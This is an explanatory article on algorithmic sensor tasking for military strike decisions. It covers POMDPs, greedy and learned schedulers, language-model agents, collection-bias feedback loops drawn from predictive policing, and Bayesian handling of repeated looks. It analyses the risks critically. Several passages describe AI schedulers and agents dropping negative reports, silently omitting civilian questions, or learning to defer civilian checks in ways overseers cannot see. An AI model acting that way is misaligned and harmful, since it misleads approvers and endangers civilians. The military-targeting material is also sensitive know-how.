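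Engineers describe problems like this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the software sees reports, not the true situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action chosen. The inputs are:

- the possible situations, such as a hostile or harmless compound
- the available actions
- the chance of each report in each situation
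- the chance that the situation changes, for example because the cell leaves after dark
- a reward for each result

The software keeps a probability for every possible situation and updates these probabilities after each look. It chooses looks to maximize the expected total reward over the whole period, often giving later rewards less weight. It outputs a policy, a rule that gives the next look for any set of probabilities, so a surprising report in the first hour changes the looks chosen in the second.

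Nobody can solve the full problem exactly at a useful size. In *VISTA*, Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues (2026) count up to (N + 1)^M joint assignments for a single step in which each of M sensors can observe one of N objects or none. For 10 sensors and 30 objects, that is about 820 trillion assignments before the software considers the next step.

Newman and DeSena's prototypes therefore used one program to plan the aircraft's routes several steps ahead and another to point the sensors. The sensor program tried many random assignments and kept the best. It looked only one step ahead but started over every few seconds. The team ran these programs in simulations of irregular warfare set in Baghdad and the Kabul region.

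Pseudo-tracks also give the software a reason to look at places where it has found nothing. A pseudo-track is an invented entry that stands for an undiscovered object. Its probability falls when a sensor searches the spot without finding anything, then climbs back towards a preset maximum while no sensor looks. An unwatched back wall would therefore become a higher priority over time if somebody had placed a pseudo-track there. In the published examples, the pseudo-tracks stand on a grid, at major road junctions, or along the likely path of a lost target. They draw sensors towards undiscovered or lost objects, so the score would need a separate term for evidence that a known target is harmless.

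The program that pointed the sensors accounted for the cost of misidentifying an object, using costs an operator supplied. In Newman and DeSena's example, the cost of misjudging a threat as safe is the damage the threat then causes, and the cost of misjudging a safe object as a threat is "expending resources on responding to a nonexistent threat". An operator could enter a much higher cost for the second mistake to represent people killed by it, and the software would then give higher priority to looks that could rule it out. With only the cost described in the example, the software would give those looks little extra priority.

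POMDPs typically fail when the true situation is missing from their list of possibilities. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes surveillance aircraft that start with a finite set of "threat prototypes", such as aggressive radar use or passive sensing, and assumes that intelligence staff have identified these before take-off. Those prototypes concern danger to the aircraft, but a closed list would cause the same problem at the compound. If the model allowed only "militia base" and "empty house", the home of a family with a haulage business would look like a militia base because trucks come and go. As a partial remedy, Richards and colleagues suggest including "none of the above" among the possible identities. The software can then register that the evidence doesn't fit the other options, but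 nothing in the model directs it to look for signs of a family home, such as washing lines.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Greedy selection is the most common shortcut. The software takes the look with the highest score, updates the other scores, takes the next highest, and never reverses a choice. It needs the same inputs as the method that supplies the scores, and it produces a short, ordered list of looks. It is attractive because it is fast, and under certain conditions it guarantees a minimum quality for the selection.

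The main condition is that the score is submodular, meaning that a look adds less when the software already has other looks. Information gain has this property when the sensor's errors are independent from one look to the next. In the compound example, the first hour of look A adds 0.397 bits. If the drone could repeat it, the second hour would add only about 0.213 bits. The other condition is that an extra look must never lower the total score.

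Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the guarantee in 1978. Suppose the software can choose k looks. At every step, some look in the best possible set would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current score and the best score, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is 25 percent for two looks and never more than about 37 percent. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 75 percent of the best score with two looks and at least 63 percent with any number.

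The proof assumes that the only limit is the number of looks. In the dusk example, one look also had a deadline, and the hour-by-hour choice reached about 74 percent of the best total. A weaker guarantee, 50 percent of the best total, covers cases like that. Greedy selection also does badly when two looks are useful only together. A picture of a truck leaving the compound and a picture of a truck at the rocket site may each reveal little, but comparing them could establish that both show the same truck. If each picture scores almost nothing by itself, the software may request neither.

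Greedy rules can come close to better methods on easy problems. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, with 3 satellites and 200 clustered requests, a greedy rule collected a total value of 1,020.6 when the satellites had half the standard energy and storage, and 1,028.1 when they had 1.5 times the standard. In a related test of the same size, the exact solver collected about 1,033.6 within its time limit. The gap grew in the larger cases. The theorem does not cover this greedy rule, which takes the requests in random order and keeps the best of several attempts.

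Whichever version applies, the guarantee concerns only the score, not whether the score is sensible. With the civilian weight at 0.2, greedy selection picks A and B, and no other pair scores higher. If the drone could repeat looks, the result would be worse for the civilians, because a second hour of A would score 0.213, more than either B or C. The drone would then spend both hours checking whether the compound is hostile.

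### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the software trains on a simulator, adjusting itself to earn more total reward over each simulated mission. The designers choose what earns reward. Most of the calculation is done before the real mission, so the software can then choose the next look within moments, based on the state of the sensors and targets.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained such a system to point telescopes and radars at satellites and debris in orbit. They posed the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which each sensor acts on its own limited view and all the sensors share one reward for keeping the catalogue of objects up to date. At each step, a filter cuts the catalogue to a short list of candidates. A neural network compares the candidates with one another and with the other sensors, then picks one for the sensor to observe or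 has the sensor hold still.

With 30 objects, the system brought the catalogue up to date 31.2 percent faster than an older learning method. In a large simulated network, it left 97.5 percent less uncertainty after five hours than the strongest conventional method. The team also ran it on up to 20,000 objects without retraining. However, the simulator made the problem easier in ways that matter for targeting. Its objects follow predictable orbits and never manoeuvre, and it leaves out detecting an object and deciding which one the sensor has seen. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe their uncertainty measure as a stand-in for testing, not a forecast of real catalogue accuracy.

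The short list is an obvious possible source of bias, because the network cannot choose an object that the filter has dropped. Scoring observations by ease of viewing is another. In the tests with fixed ground sensors, the designers scored the quality of an observation by the object's distance (weighted 0.65), its nearness to the centre of the view (0.25) and its size (0.10). These weights reflect real physics, but they also train the system to favour near and conspicuous objects. The paper warns that policies driven by immediate value may neglect objects that are hard to observe. On the ground, such a policy might favour an open gate over a walled yard because the gate is easier to observe.

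A system can also learn from its reward a habit that nobody programmed. Yin and colleagues trained a system to maximise the value of completed requests, and it still completed about 87 percent of requests when the satellites had only half their usual energy and storage. They suggest that it may have learned to put off low-value observations and save its resources for better ones. If that is right, the system could delay a low-value civilian check until the end of the day. No line in the program would order the delay, so an engineer could find it only by watching how the trained system behaves.

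### What a language-model agent changes

All these methods start after somebody has turned the problem into numbers, but a language-model agent can start from a sentence, such as "Find out before dark whether the militia's cell is in the compound." In Davidovic's description, a language model interprets the goal and plans the steps, outside tools such as databases and sensors do the work, and a memory records earlier steps. The agent works in a loop.

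The agent begins by breaking its instruction into smaller questions. Davidovic's example is an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, which an agent might divide into maintaining surveillance coverage, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors. It could reorder those tasks as soon as a new radar contact appeared. For the compound, it might write much the same list of questions as staff officers would. The instruction about the cell does not mention families, so the agent would include a question about them only if it inferred that the question mattered or if its standing instructions required one.

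Next the agent picks a tool, which might mean requesting a drone pass, searching old intercepts, or running one of the ranking programs described above. Then it reads the result, which can require interpretation. Davidovic imagines a radar that records a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker records 38. The agent could conclude that both sensors detected the same vehicle from different angles and with different delays. This conclusion, which may well be correct, determines whether the file contains one vehicle or two.

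Finally, the agent decides whether to look again, ask a person or stop. In Davidovic's account, it can do any of these on its own initiative. It can also remember which sensors worked well in which surroundings and what level of confidence to accept there. The level of confidence it requires could therefore change from one mission to the next without anyone resetting it.

Some of these choices leave a numerical record, some leave only text, and some leave no record. This table applies Davidovic's description to the compound, and a particular design could record more than the table shows.

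| Choice | What exists as a number | What may exist only in words, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Which smaller questions to ask | A weight for each question, if the designers require one | The list of questions, and the reason for leaving one out |
| Which tool to use | Flight time, range, and the coordinates and hours in the order | Why this tool and not another |
| What a result means | The image classifier's confidence and the measured speeds | How the agent reconciled reports that disagree |
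| Whether to look again | Sensor hours left, and the information gain if the agent runs a program to calculate it | The judgement that the evidence is still thin |
| Whether to ask a person | A threshold, if the designers set one | The judgement that a matter needs a person |
| When to stop | A deadline, a limit on steps or a required confidence | The judgement that the agent has met the goal |

The language model's internal calculations determine which words come next, and none of them corresponds to the 0.2 that removed look C. If the agent writes that it is 90 percent confident, that figure may not come from the sensor's error rates unless the agent ran a program that combined them. Designers could require the agent to enter priors and weights into such a program. Staff could then inspect those numbers, though a language model would have chosen them.

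This makes an omission harder to find. Someone who opens the ranking program's settings can see that civilian presence has a weight of 0.2 and can change it. If an agent never writes the question "Do families live there?", the effect is the same as a weight of zero, but there is no setting to correct.

The same flexibility could also help. A scheduler with fixed weights would carry on to the second compound even after the drone's camera had shown children in the yard, while an agent might respond by adding the civilian check itself. Davidovic argues from how such agents work and reports no trial, so we can't tell from her paper whether the flexibility would help or harm more often.

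What the agent asks people about depends heavily on how the designers word the instruction to ask for help. A rule to consult someone whenever the classifier's confidence falls below 70 percent is easy to check. If the instruction is to consult someone "when uncertain", the agent has to decide what counts as uncertain, and it would probably raise doubts about the evidence it has rather than gaps in it. A staff officer might then be asked whether the object in a man's hands is a rifle, without any indication that the drone has yet to see the back wall.

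## How unwatched places drop out of the evidence

A drone reports only from places where a person or software has sent it. If it spends a week over one district, the resulting map of militia activity will show marks there and blank space in neighboring districts. The blank space could mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. Collection bias across an area begins when staff or software treat unobserved places as quiet. The unobserved hours aren't a random sample of all hours either, because somebody chose to send the drone elsewhere, often to places where earlier surveillance had found more activity.

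### Two districts with the same activity

Suppose the headquarters in the compound example splits the land beside the supply road into two districts. Militia vehicles are equally common in both, and the drone detects 10 for every 100 hours it spends over either. But last year's rockets came from the first district, so the drone has spent 60 of its last 100 hours there and 40 over the second. Its report shows 6 detections in the first district and 4 in the second.

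If a rule then sends the drone wherever it found the most, the first district gets all 100 hours. The next report shows 10 finds there and 0 in the other district.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, first report | 60 | 40 |
| Detections | 6 | 4 |
| Detections per 100 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Hours, next report | 100 | 0 |
| Detections | 10 | 0 |
| Detections per 100 hours | 10 | Unknown |

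Every count in both reports is correct. An analyst who divided detections by hours of observation in the first report would have found that the districts had the same detection rate. The second report doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody can calculate a rate for the second district from 0 detections in 0 hours.

Past detections determine where sensors are sent next, and therefore where new detections can occur. Those new detections go onto the map that guides the following week's flights. Engineers may also use them to retrain the detection software, which makes the bias harder to undo. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) lists data sets that under-represent some populations or environments among the sources of bias in military AI. Software that has learned mostly from the first district might miss half the vehicles in the second, where people drive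 different models and park under trees. If the drone then spent 100 hours over each district, it would report 10 vehicles in the first and 5 in the second, and dividing by hours would no longer show that the districts are equally active.

The same gap in training data can cause a system to miss civilians. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its data set contained too few of them.

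The compound is in the first district. Its target file could now include the true statement that all of last week's detections came from the surrounding district. That might well make an approver more suspicious of the compound, even though the district is no more active than its neighbour. The district may not be active at all, because if the software wrongly flags 10 farm trucks per 100 hours, the reports will again be split 6 to 4 and then 10 to 0.

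### The loop in predictive policing

Researchers have studied this loop closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug-crime records from Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of where people used drugs, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

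Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. For each day of 2011, it flagged the places with the highest predicted crime. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the flagged places. When they added those finds to the data, the algorithm's predictions became steadily more concentrated in the places it had already flagged.

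The Oakland study is limited as evidence about real patrols. The Markup (2021) points out that no police force had used the study's predictions. PredPol told Mic that it avoided predicting drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The records also included incidents that led to no arrest, according to HRDAG, the human rights data group that published the researchers' answers to critics. The study therefore shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, and the size of the loop depends on the assumed 20 percent.

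In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically why the loop occurs. They imagine an urn in which red balls represent recorded crimes in area A and black balls represent those in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The basic model assumes that the software keeps only a count of crimes, that the officer finds crime at the area's true rate, and that nobody else reports any.

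When the true rates are equal, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value instead of reliably approaching one half, and the odds of each value depend only on the starting numbers. With 6 red balls and 4 black, the average outcome is 60 percent red, and there is about a three-in-four chance that the first area ends up with more than half the patrols.

When the rates differ, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

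n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Here n is the number of balls for an area and λ is its true crime rate. The formula multiplies the two, so the result for an area rises with past attention as well as with crime. A small difference in the true rate then compounds. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent.

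This drift can take a very long time. With 10 balls of each colour at the start, area A would typically still receive about a quarter of the patrols after a million detections. The drone in the two-district example abandons the second district at once only because it always goes where the count is highest. A tasking agent that split its hours in proportion to past detections would drift much more slowly, if at all.

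Larger differences produce the effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, using an urn model in which old records gradually dropped out. A fair split, in proportion to incidents, would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending all of them there.

Residents' reports reduce the error because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If the software weights residents' reports and officers' finds equally, the formula from Ensign and colleagues puts the first area at about 60 percent, near the correct figure. This assumes residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

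The proposed correction discards some of what the officer finds. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in area A, the software drops 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in B. In the first drone report, the method would keep 40 percent of the 6 detections from one district and 60 percent of the 4 from the other, which is 2.4 on average for each. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought predictions close to the true ratio, though they remained noisy. But it can't repair the second drone report, where the drone spent all its hours in one district. It would discard all 10 detections from that district and have none from the other, so it works only if the drone keeps spending some time in every district.

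*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic simulation than the urn, based on crime records from Baltimore, and varies the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported it. Over 300 days, PredPol's distribution of officers among neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings. The bias didn't grow constantly as it does in the urn, because a change in where crime occurred could temporarily pull patrols away from a favoured area. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

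The simulations don't show how much real detections depend on where people look. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites figures from New York, where police changed how and where they enforced the law against possessing marijuana in public. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Recorded arrests by the public housing police rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana use may have changed too, but hardly enough to explain such a large shift between units.

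### Which assumptions hold for military sensors

PredPol's formula came from the study of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a simple explanation for why the formula works better for earthquakes, which is that "you have seismographs everywhere". Drones, like police patrols, cover only some places, so the urn model's central assumption applies to them too. An unwatched place produces no detections, so a rule that follows past detections will tend to leave it unwatched.

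The assumption of accurate outside reports is much weaker in a war. Residents may fear the militia, distrust the foreign army or have no way to contact it. Isaac recounts that even in peacetime, people in minority neighbourhoods of Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where few victims reported crimes had fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

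News reports have similar gaps. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) warns that coverage in ACLED, a database of political violence, can vary with media density, source networks and the political visibility of the violence. A headquarters that used news reports to fill in its map of the second district might still miss events that journalists hadn't covered.

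Police models also treat an area's crime rate as fixed, but a militia can respond to the drone and so influence the evidence the approver sees. If it hears the drone over the first district every day, it may move to the second. Detections in the first district then fall, which ought to be a warning, but the second district still shows 0 because nobody is watching it. The militia could also leave a few old trucks in the first district as decoys. Each truck would add a detection and make the rule more likely to keep the drone there.

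Other differences could weaken the loop. A target file holds images and identities as well as a count, so analysts may notice that six detections are the same truck. Commanders also have good reasons to concentrate sensors, such as a convoy due on one stretch of road. Uneven coverage becomes a problem when someone compares districts without allowing for how closely each was watched.

Published measurements of the loop come mainly from policing, but recent satellite research describes systems with the parts needed to produce it. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025), by engineers at the Technion in Israel, describes software that analyses earlier images, generates new targets and schedules satellites to photograph them. It raises an alert when a new image differs enough from the average of past images of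 the same place. This trigger can't work for a place with no past images, because there is no average to compare against. The design can also take alerts from outside sources, such as the position signals that ships broadcast, which fills some of the gap but doesn't help with ships that have switched off their transmitters.

False alarms can also enter such a cycle. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes satellites that add detected fires to a list of priority targets. A confidence filter kept many false detections off the list, but some still got through. An unnecessary photograph of a field does little harm in firefighting, but if one false alarm led to repeated visits to a farm, those visits would add to the record of attention to that farm in a strike file.

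### Cloud, orbits, air defences and phones

Some gaps in coverage arise no matter how staff or software prioritise observations. Gaps caused by cloud come closest to being random, because cloud hides a district whether or not the militia is there. But cloud is more common in some seasons and valleys than in others. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) describes planning software that uses weather data from other satellites to avoid taking cloudy images. This makes sense for each image, but over a rainy season it could leave very few images of the cloudiest places.

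A satellite can image a place only when it passes over, and an ordinary camera needs daylight, so activity at night may go unrecorded unless a radar satellite or another suitable sensor is available. The militia may be able to predict the passes and move trucks between them. Coverage can vary even around a peaceful American city. *SatDepth* (2025) maps the available high-resolution images of the Jacksonville area and shows that they are sparse towards the edges. Walls and trees also block the view of smaller areas. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, lists obscured objects, turbulence and changing lines of sight among the difficulties of interpreting drone video.

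Enemy air defences and jamming leave gaps in the evidence. Commanders keep drones away from missiles, so the most heavily defended ground may yield the fewest detections. Jamming can cut a drone's control link or drown out the signals an intercept team is listening for. An area with no detections might therefore be where the enemy is working hardest to stay hidden. Dividing detections by flying hours would not fix this, because the drone may have spent its few hours at the safe edge of the district.

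Phone intercepts cover only people who carry and use phones. The article *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a civilian example from Boston, where volunteers' phones recorded bumps in the road as they drove. If poorer residents own fewer smartphones, such a system will underrepresent them. In the militia's town, a map of phone signals could miss young children, poor families, and fighters careful enough to leave their phones at home. The map could also draw attention to the wrong people. Bruun and Bo describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them.

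Political and commercial priorities decide which places get sensors at all, and sometimes which images survive. Nobody saved the Landsat 5 satellite's images of large parts of equatorial Africa because there were too few commercial buyers, so *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025) had to exclude projects that started before 2002. An analyst who wants to know whether a compound was a family home ten years ago may find no images of it because of another government's past budget decisions.

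### The case that software widens coverage

A human collection manager who has found trucks in the first district also has reason to send the drone back there, and may have less time to check the hours spent over each district. Software can track thousands of places and flag one that no drone has visited for a month.

The best comparison again comes from policing, where Semsar and colleagues tested PredPol against simpler maps of past crime, the traditional way to choose hot spots. Both produced feedback loops. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and spread officers most evenly in six. But its bias grew faster, and by the last day a map based on a longer history detected more crime than PredPol in six settings. An army that tested a tasking agent for only a few weeks could therefore see the improvement and miss the later decline.

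PredPol's founders studied their software in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This counts against the idea that software is always worse than people. But Semsar and colleagues note that the founders did not examine where police became concentrated after long use, which is where a feedback loop would show up.

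Engineers can also build wide coverage into the task. *Coverage-Recon* (2025) has drones scan the whole area before they concentrate on the parts of a 3D map that need more detail. Its designers have not yet worked out in detail how to set the switching point. *Adaptive search with path-constrained mobile sensors using multi-arm bandits* (2026) defines a search as finished only when the software has labelled every location. Either design would have sent the drone over the second district.

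Software can also record absence more carefully than a map of detections does. *AeroBelief* (2026) keeps a probability that the target is in each patch of ground. When the drone finds nothing, the software lowers the probability only where the sensor could have seen the target, so it doesn't treat unvisited patches as empty. In the controlled test of noisy sensors, the software had the sensor's error rates, which a headquarters facing decoys and camouflage would not have. Ranking possible observations by information gain can also send the drone to an unwatched district, but only if someone has entered a question about it.

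These designs make it plausible that a tasking agent could cover an area more evenly than a busy staff would, but they do not show that fielded agents do so. How evenly an agent covers an area would depend on its reward. An agent rewarded for detections has an incentive to return to the first district, however many places it can track.

A fixed schedule is a simpler way to widen coverage, and satellites already provide one. According to *EarthView* (2025), the European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the whole Earth every five days, with each pixel covering 10 to 60 metres. The American company Maxar offers pixels as small as 0.3 metres, but it takes those images on demand and revisits places less often. A Sentinel-2 image could show a new road in the second district, but somebody would have to request a closer look to see who was using it.

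Watching more places more closely also puts the people who live there under more surveillance. Bruun and Bo acknowledge this as a major drawback of making military data more representative, because an army has to collect more data about local civilians to reflect them better.

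## How repeated looks build a case against one target

Once a drone is watching one compound, each new look adds to the case for or against a strike. One report of armed men at the gate might not persuade an approver, but four in an afternoon probably would. The analyst or tasking agent combining the reports has to judge how much each one adds, and can get this badly wrong even when every look is sound.

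The arithmetic is easiest using the odds of hostility, which are the probability that the compound is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless, so even odds are 1. Under Bayes' theorem, a report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that report from a hostile compound divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. The sensor in the earlier example detects hostility with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.2. A positive report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a negative report multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, so one report of each kind lowers the odds overall.

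Starting from even odds, independent looks give these results:

| Reports | Odds of hostility | Probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 4.5 | 82% |
| Two positives | 20.25 | 95% |
| Three positives | 91.1 | 99% |
| Three positives and one negative | 11.4 | 92% |

### Looks that share an error

The table's figures are correct only if errors are independent from one look to the next. Suppose a man at the gate is carrying a length of pipe, and the image classifier labels it a rifle. An hour later the drone films the same man from the same angle, and the classifier gives the same label. Staff who treat the two reports as independent will put the probability of hostility at 95 percent. But if the second report only repeats the first one's error, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 82 percent.

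Most pairs of looks fall between full independence and pure copying. If there is an even chance that the second report copies the first, and it is otherwise independent, two positives have a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 at a hostile compound and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 at a harmless one. The odds that the compound is hostile rise to about 7.1 to 1, or 88 percent.

Extra looks add less and less when errors overlap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve with equal spread. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k measurements are worth

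k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten measurements are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

An agent's sensor tasking can create this overlap. In tipping and cueing, the agent sends the drone to the compound after a satellite detection, and the analyst watching the drone's video may already know what the satellite supposedly found. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that robots become overconfident when they combine data streams that reuse the same map or starting assumption, or when one stream already includes measurements from the other. Staff would make the same mistake if they counted a drone report and an intelligence summary that quotes it as separate evidence. Using a different kind of sensor helps only if it can fail in different ways from the first.

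Someone has to notice the overlap before anyone can allow for it. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes software that relies on the operator to notice when two intelligence reports quote the same source. That is reasonable for two reports with named sources, but much harder when an agent has condensed forty looks into a paragraph. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) instead uses records of how each piece of data was acquired or derived to decide what counts as separate evidence before combining any of it.

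Some language models handle shared errors very well when told about them. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and told the models exactly how strongly reports from the same source were related. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, gave related reports too much weight. When three agreeing reports were complete duplicates and should have counted as one, Haiku counted them as about 2.9.

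Telling the models to count each source only once did not reliably help. The instruction brought Haiku closer to the correct probability when the reports were duplicates, but took it further away when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded real evidence. At the compound, nobody could tell the agent how strongly the classifier's mistakes at noon and at one o'clock are related. The experiment shows that the best models can do the calculation, but not how well they would estimate the overlap themselves.

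### Negatives that never reach the file

Suppose four independent looks at the compound produced three positives and one negative. Together, they support a 92 percent probability that the compound is hostile. If the target file omits the negative, the other three support a 99 percent probability. The apparent chance that the compound is harmless falls from about 1 in 12 to 1 in 92, even though every report in the file is accurate.

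Uneventful observations can drop out of the record without anyone trying to hide them. An analyst might log an hour without armed men as "nothing to report" and leave it out of the summary. Detection software might save a record only when it detects something. A language-model agent that shortens its notes could keep the mention of a rifle and drop the mention of the three quiet hours that followed.

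The effect grows with the number of looks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2, a harmless compound produces an average of two false positives in ten independent looks. If only positives reach the file, two are enough to put the estimated probability of hostility at 95 percent. The chance of getting at least two is 62 percent in ten looks and 93 percent in twenty, so an agent that keeps looking and files only positives could build a strong case against almost any compound. A complete record of two positives and eight negatives would put the probability of hostility at about 1 in 800,000.

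Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, state the general condition for a related statistic, the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if nothing were going on. A reader can take a reported p-value at face value only if the experimenter would have reported something whatever happened, even after an unsuccessful search. An approver who receives a file only when a search succeeds has much the same reason to doubt it, unless the file also lists the looks that found nothing.

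### Questions that fit both explanations

Some observations don't help an approver judge whether a target is hostile, however clearly the camera records them. Men loading containers into a car could be bombers with explosives or aid workers with water, an ambiguity that figured in the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul. If both groups load containers on 90 percent of days, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds of hostility don't change. An agent that treated the loading as a positive report from the usual sensor would multiply the odds by 4.5 each time. Starting from a 50 percent probability of hostility, it would report 99 percent after three days of loading, although the evidence would still support only 50 percent.

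Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that positive testing, which means checking cases where you expect to find what you are looking for, is often a good way to discover that you are wrong. Looking for confirmation therefore doesn't by itself explain how repeated looks build a case against one target.

Suppose 10 of a district's 100 compounds house militia cells, and staff have a list of 10 suspected compounds, 6 of which actually house cells. In a positive test, the drone looks at a compound on the list and has a 40 percent chance of exposing a mistake. In a negative test, it looks at one of the other 90 compounds, 4 of which house cells, so the chance is only about 4 percent. Positive tests are the better choice here because militia compounds are rare and the list is about the right length. They also expose the mistake that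 matters most before a strike, which is suspecting a harmless household. It is therefore reasonable to send the drone to a suspected compound.

Positive testing, which checks only cases that fit a hypothesis, fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth. In an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and proposed other sets of three to work out what it was. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. These always fitted, because the hidden rule was "increasing numbers". Only a set that broke their guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them that it was wrong.

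Something similar could happen at the compound. If staff believe that militiamen carry rifles, they could watch rifles go through the gate all week without learning that most men in the town carry them. They would learn that by filming a few houses that nobody suspects. The sensor's false-alarm rate of 0.2 has to come from observing places like these, since it measures how often the sensor flags harmless places. An agent that points the sensor only at suspects has no local evidence to check that figure.

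Klayman and Ha identify a separate fault, the "mistaking of nondiagnostic questions for diagnostic ones". In the experiments they use as an example, people choosing interview questions to find out whether somebody was an extrovert often picked "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. "Are you shy?" would have separated them better. For the men with the containers, a more useful question might be where the car goes next, because a delivery to a clinic fits an aid worker much better than a bomber.

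The information-gain score described earlier would be zero for the container question if somebody had entered the same 90 percent for bombers and aid workers. If the software had no entry for aid workers, it would compare bombers with an average household and give the question a high score.

### "No civilians seen"

A target file may state that the sensors saw no civilians. How reassuring that is depends on coverage. Call the prior probability that civilians are present p, the share of the relevant time that sensors watched c, and the chance of detecting civilians while watching d. For simplicity, assume that the sensors never report civilians who are not there. If civilians are present, the chance of missing them is 1 − cd, so the probability that they are present after nobody has seen them is

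p(1 − cd) / (p(1 − cd) + 1 − p)

Suppose the prior probability that civilians are present is 0.3, and sensors watching for the whole relevant period would have a 0.8 chance of detecting them. If the sensors watched for only a tenth of that period, the chance of missing civilians who are present is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. If the sensors detect no civilians, the probability that civilians are present is 0.276 / 0.976, or 28 percent, only slightly below the prior of 30 percent.

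| Share of relevant time watched | Probability that civilians are present after none were seen |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One tenth | 28% |
| Half | 20% |
| All | 8% |

An approver could read the same four words in each of these cases, and people tend to overlook missing evidence. If the file gave the hours watched, the approver could tell the 28 percent case from the 8 percent case.

The formula assumes that the hours watched are typical of the rest, but a tasking agent can easily choose hours that aren't. If it chose midday, when the light is best for spotting rifles, the family might be indoors out of the heat. The chance of detecting them would then be close to zero, and many hours of video would barely lower the probability that they are present. The same problem applies to unwatched places, such as the back wall.

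The result also depends on the prior. On a residential street, staff might start with a 0.6 probability that civilians are inside, and even complete coverage that showed none would leave a 23 percent chance that they are there. Similarly, seeing no weapons after watching a tenth of the time is weak evidence that a compound is harmless.

### When stopping at a threshold is safe

If an agent keeps looking until the probability of hostility reaches 95 percent and then stops, the result looks rigged, and under some statistical methods it would be. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that a researcher who keeps adding data and recalculating an ordinary p-value will eventually reach the usual 5 percent threshold even if there is no real effect.

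The odds used here don't have that weakness because, as Shafer and colleagues explain, the probability after a given set of reports is the same whatever the reason for stopping. Two independent positives give a 95 percent probability that a compound is hostile, whether the agent had planned two looks or stopped because both reports were positive. If the prior and the sensor's error rates are right, about 95 percent of compounds with that record are hostile.

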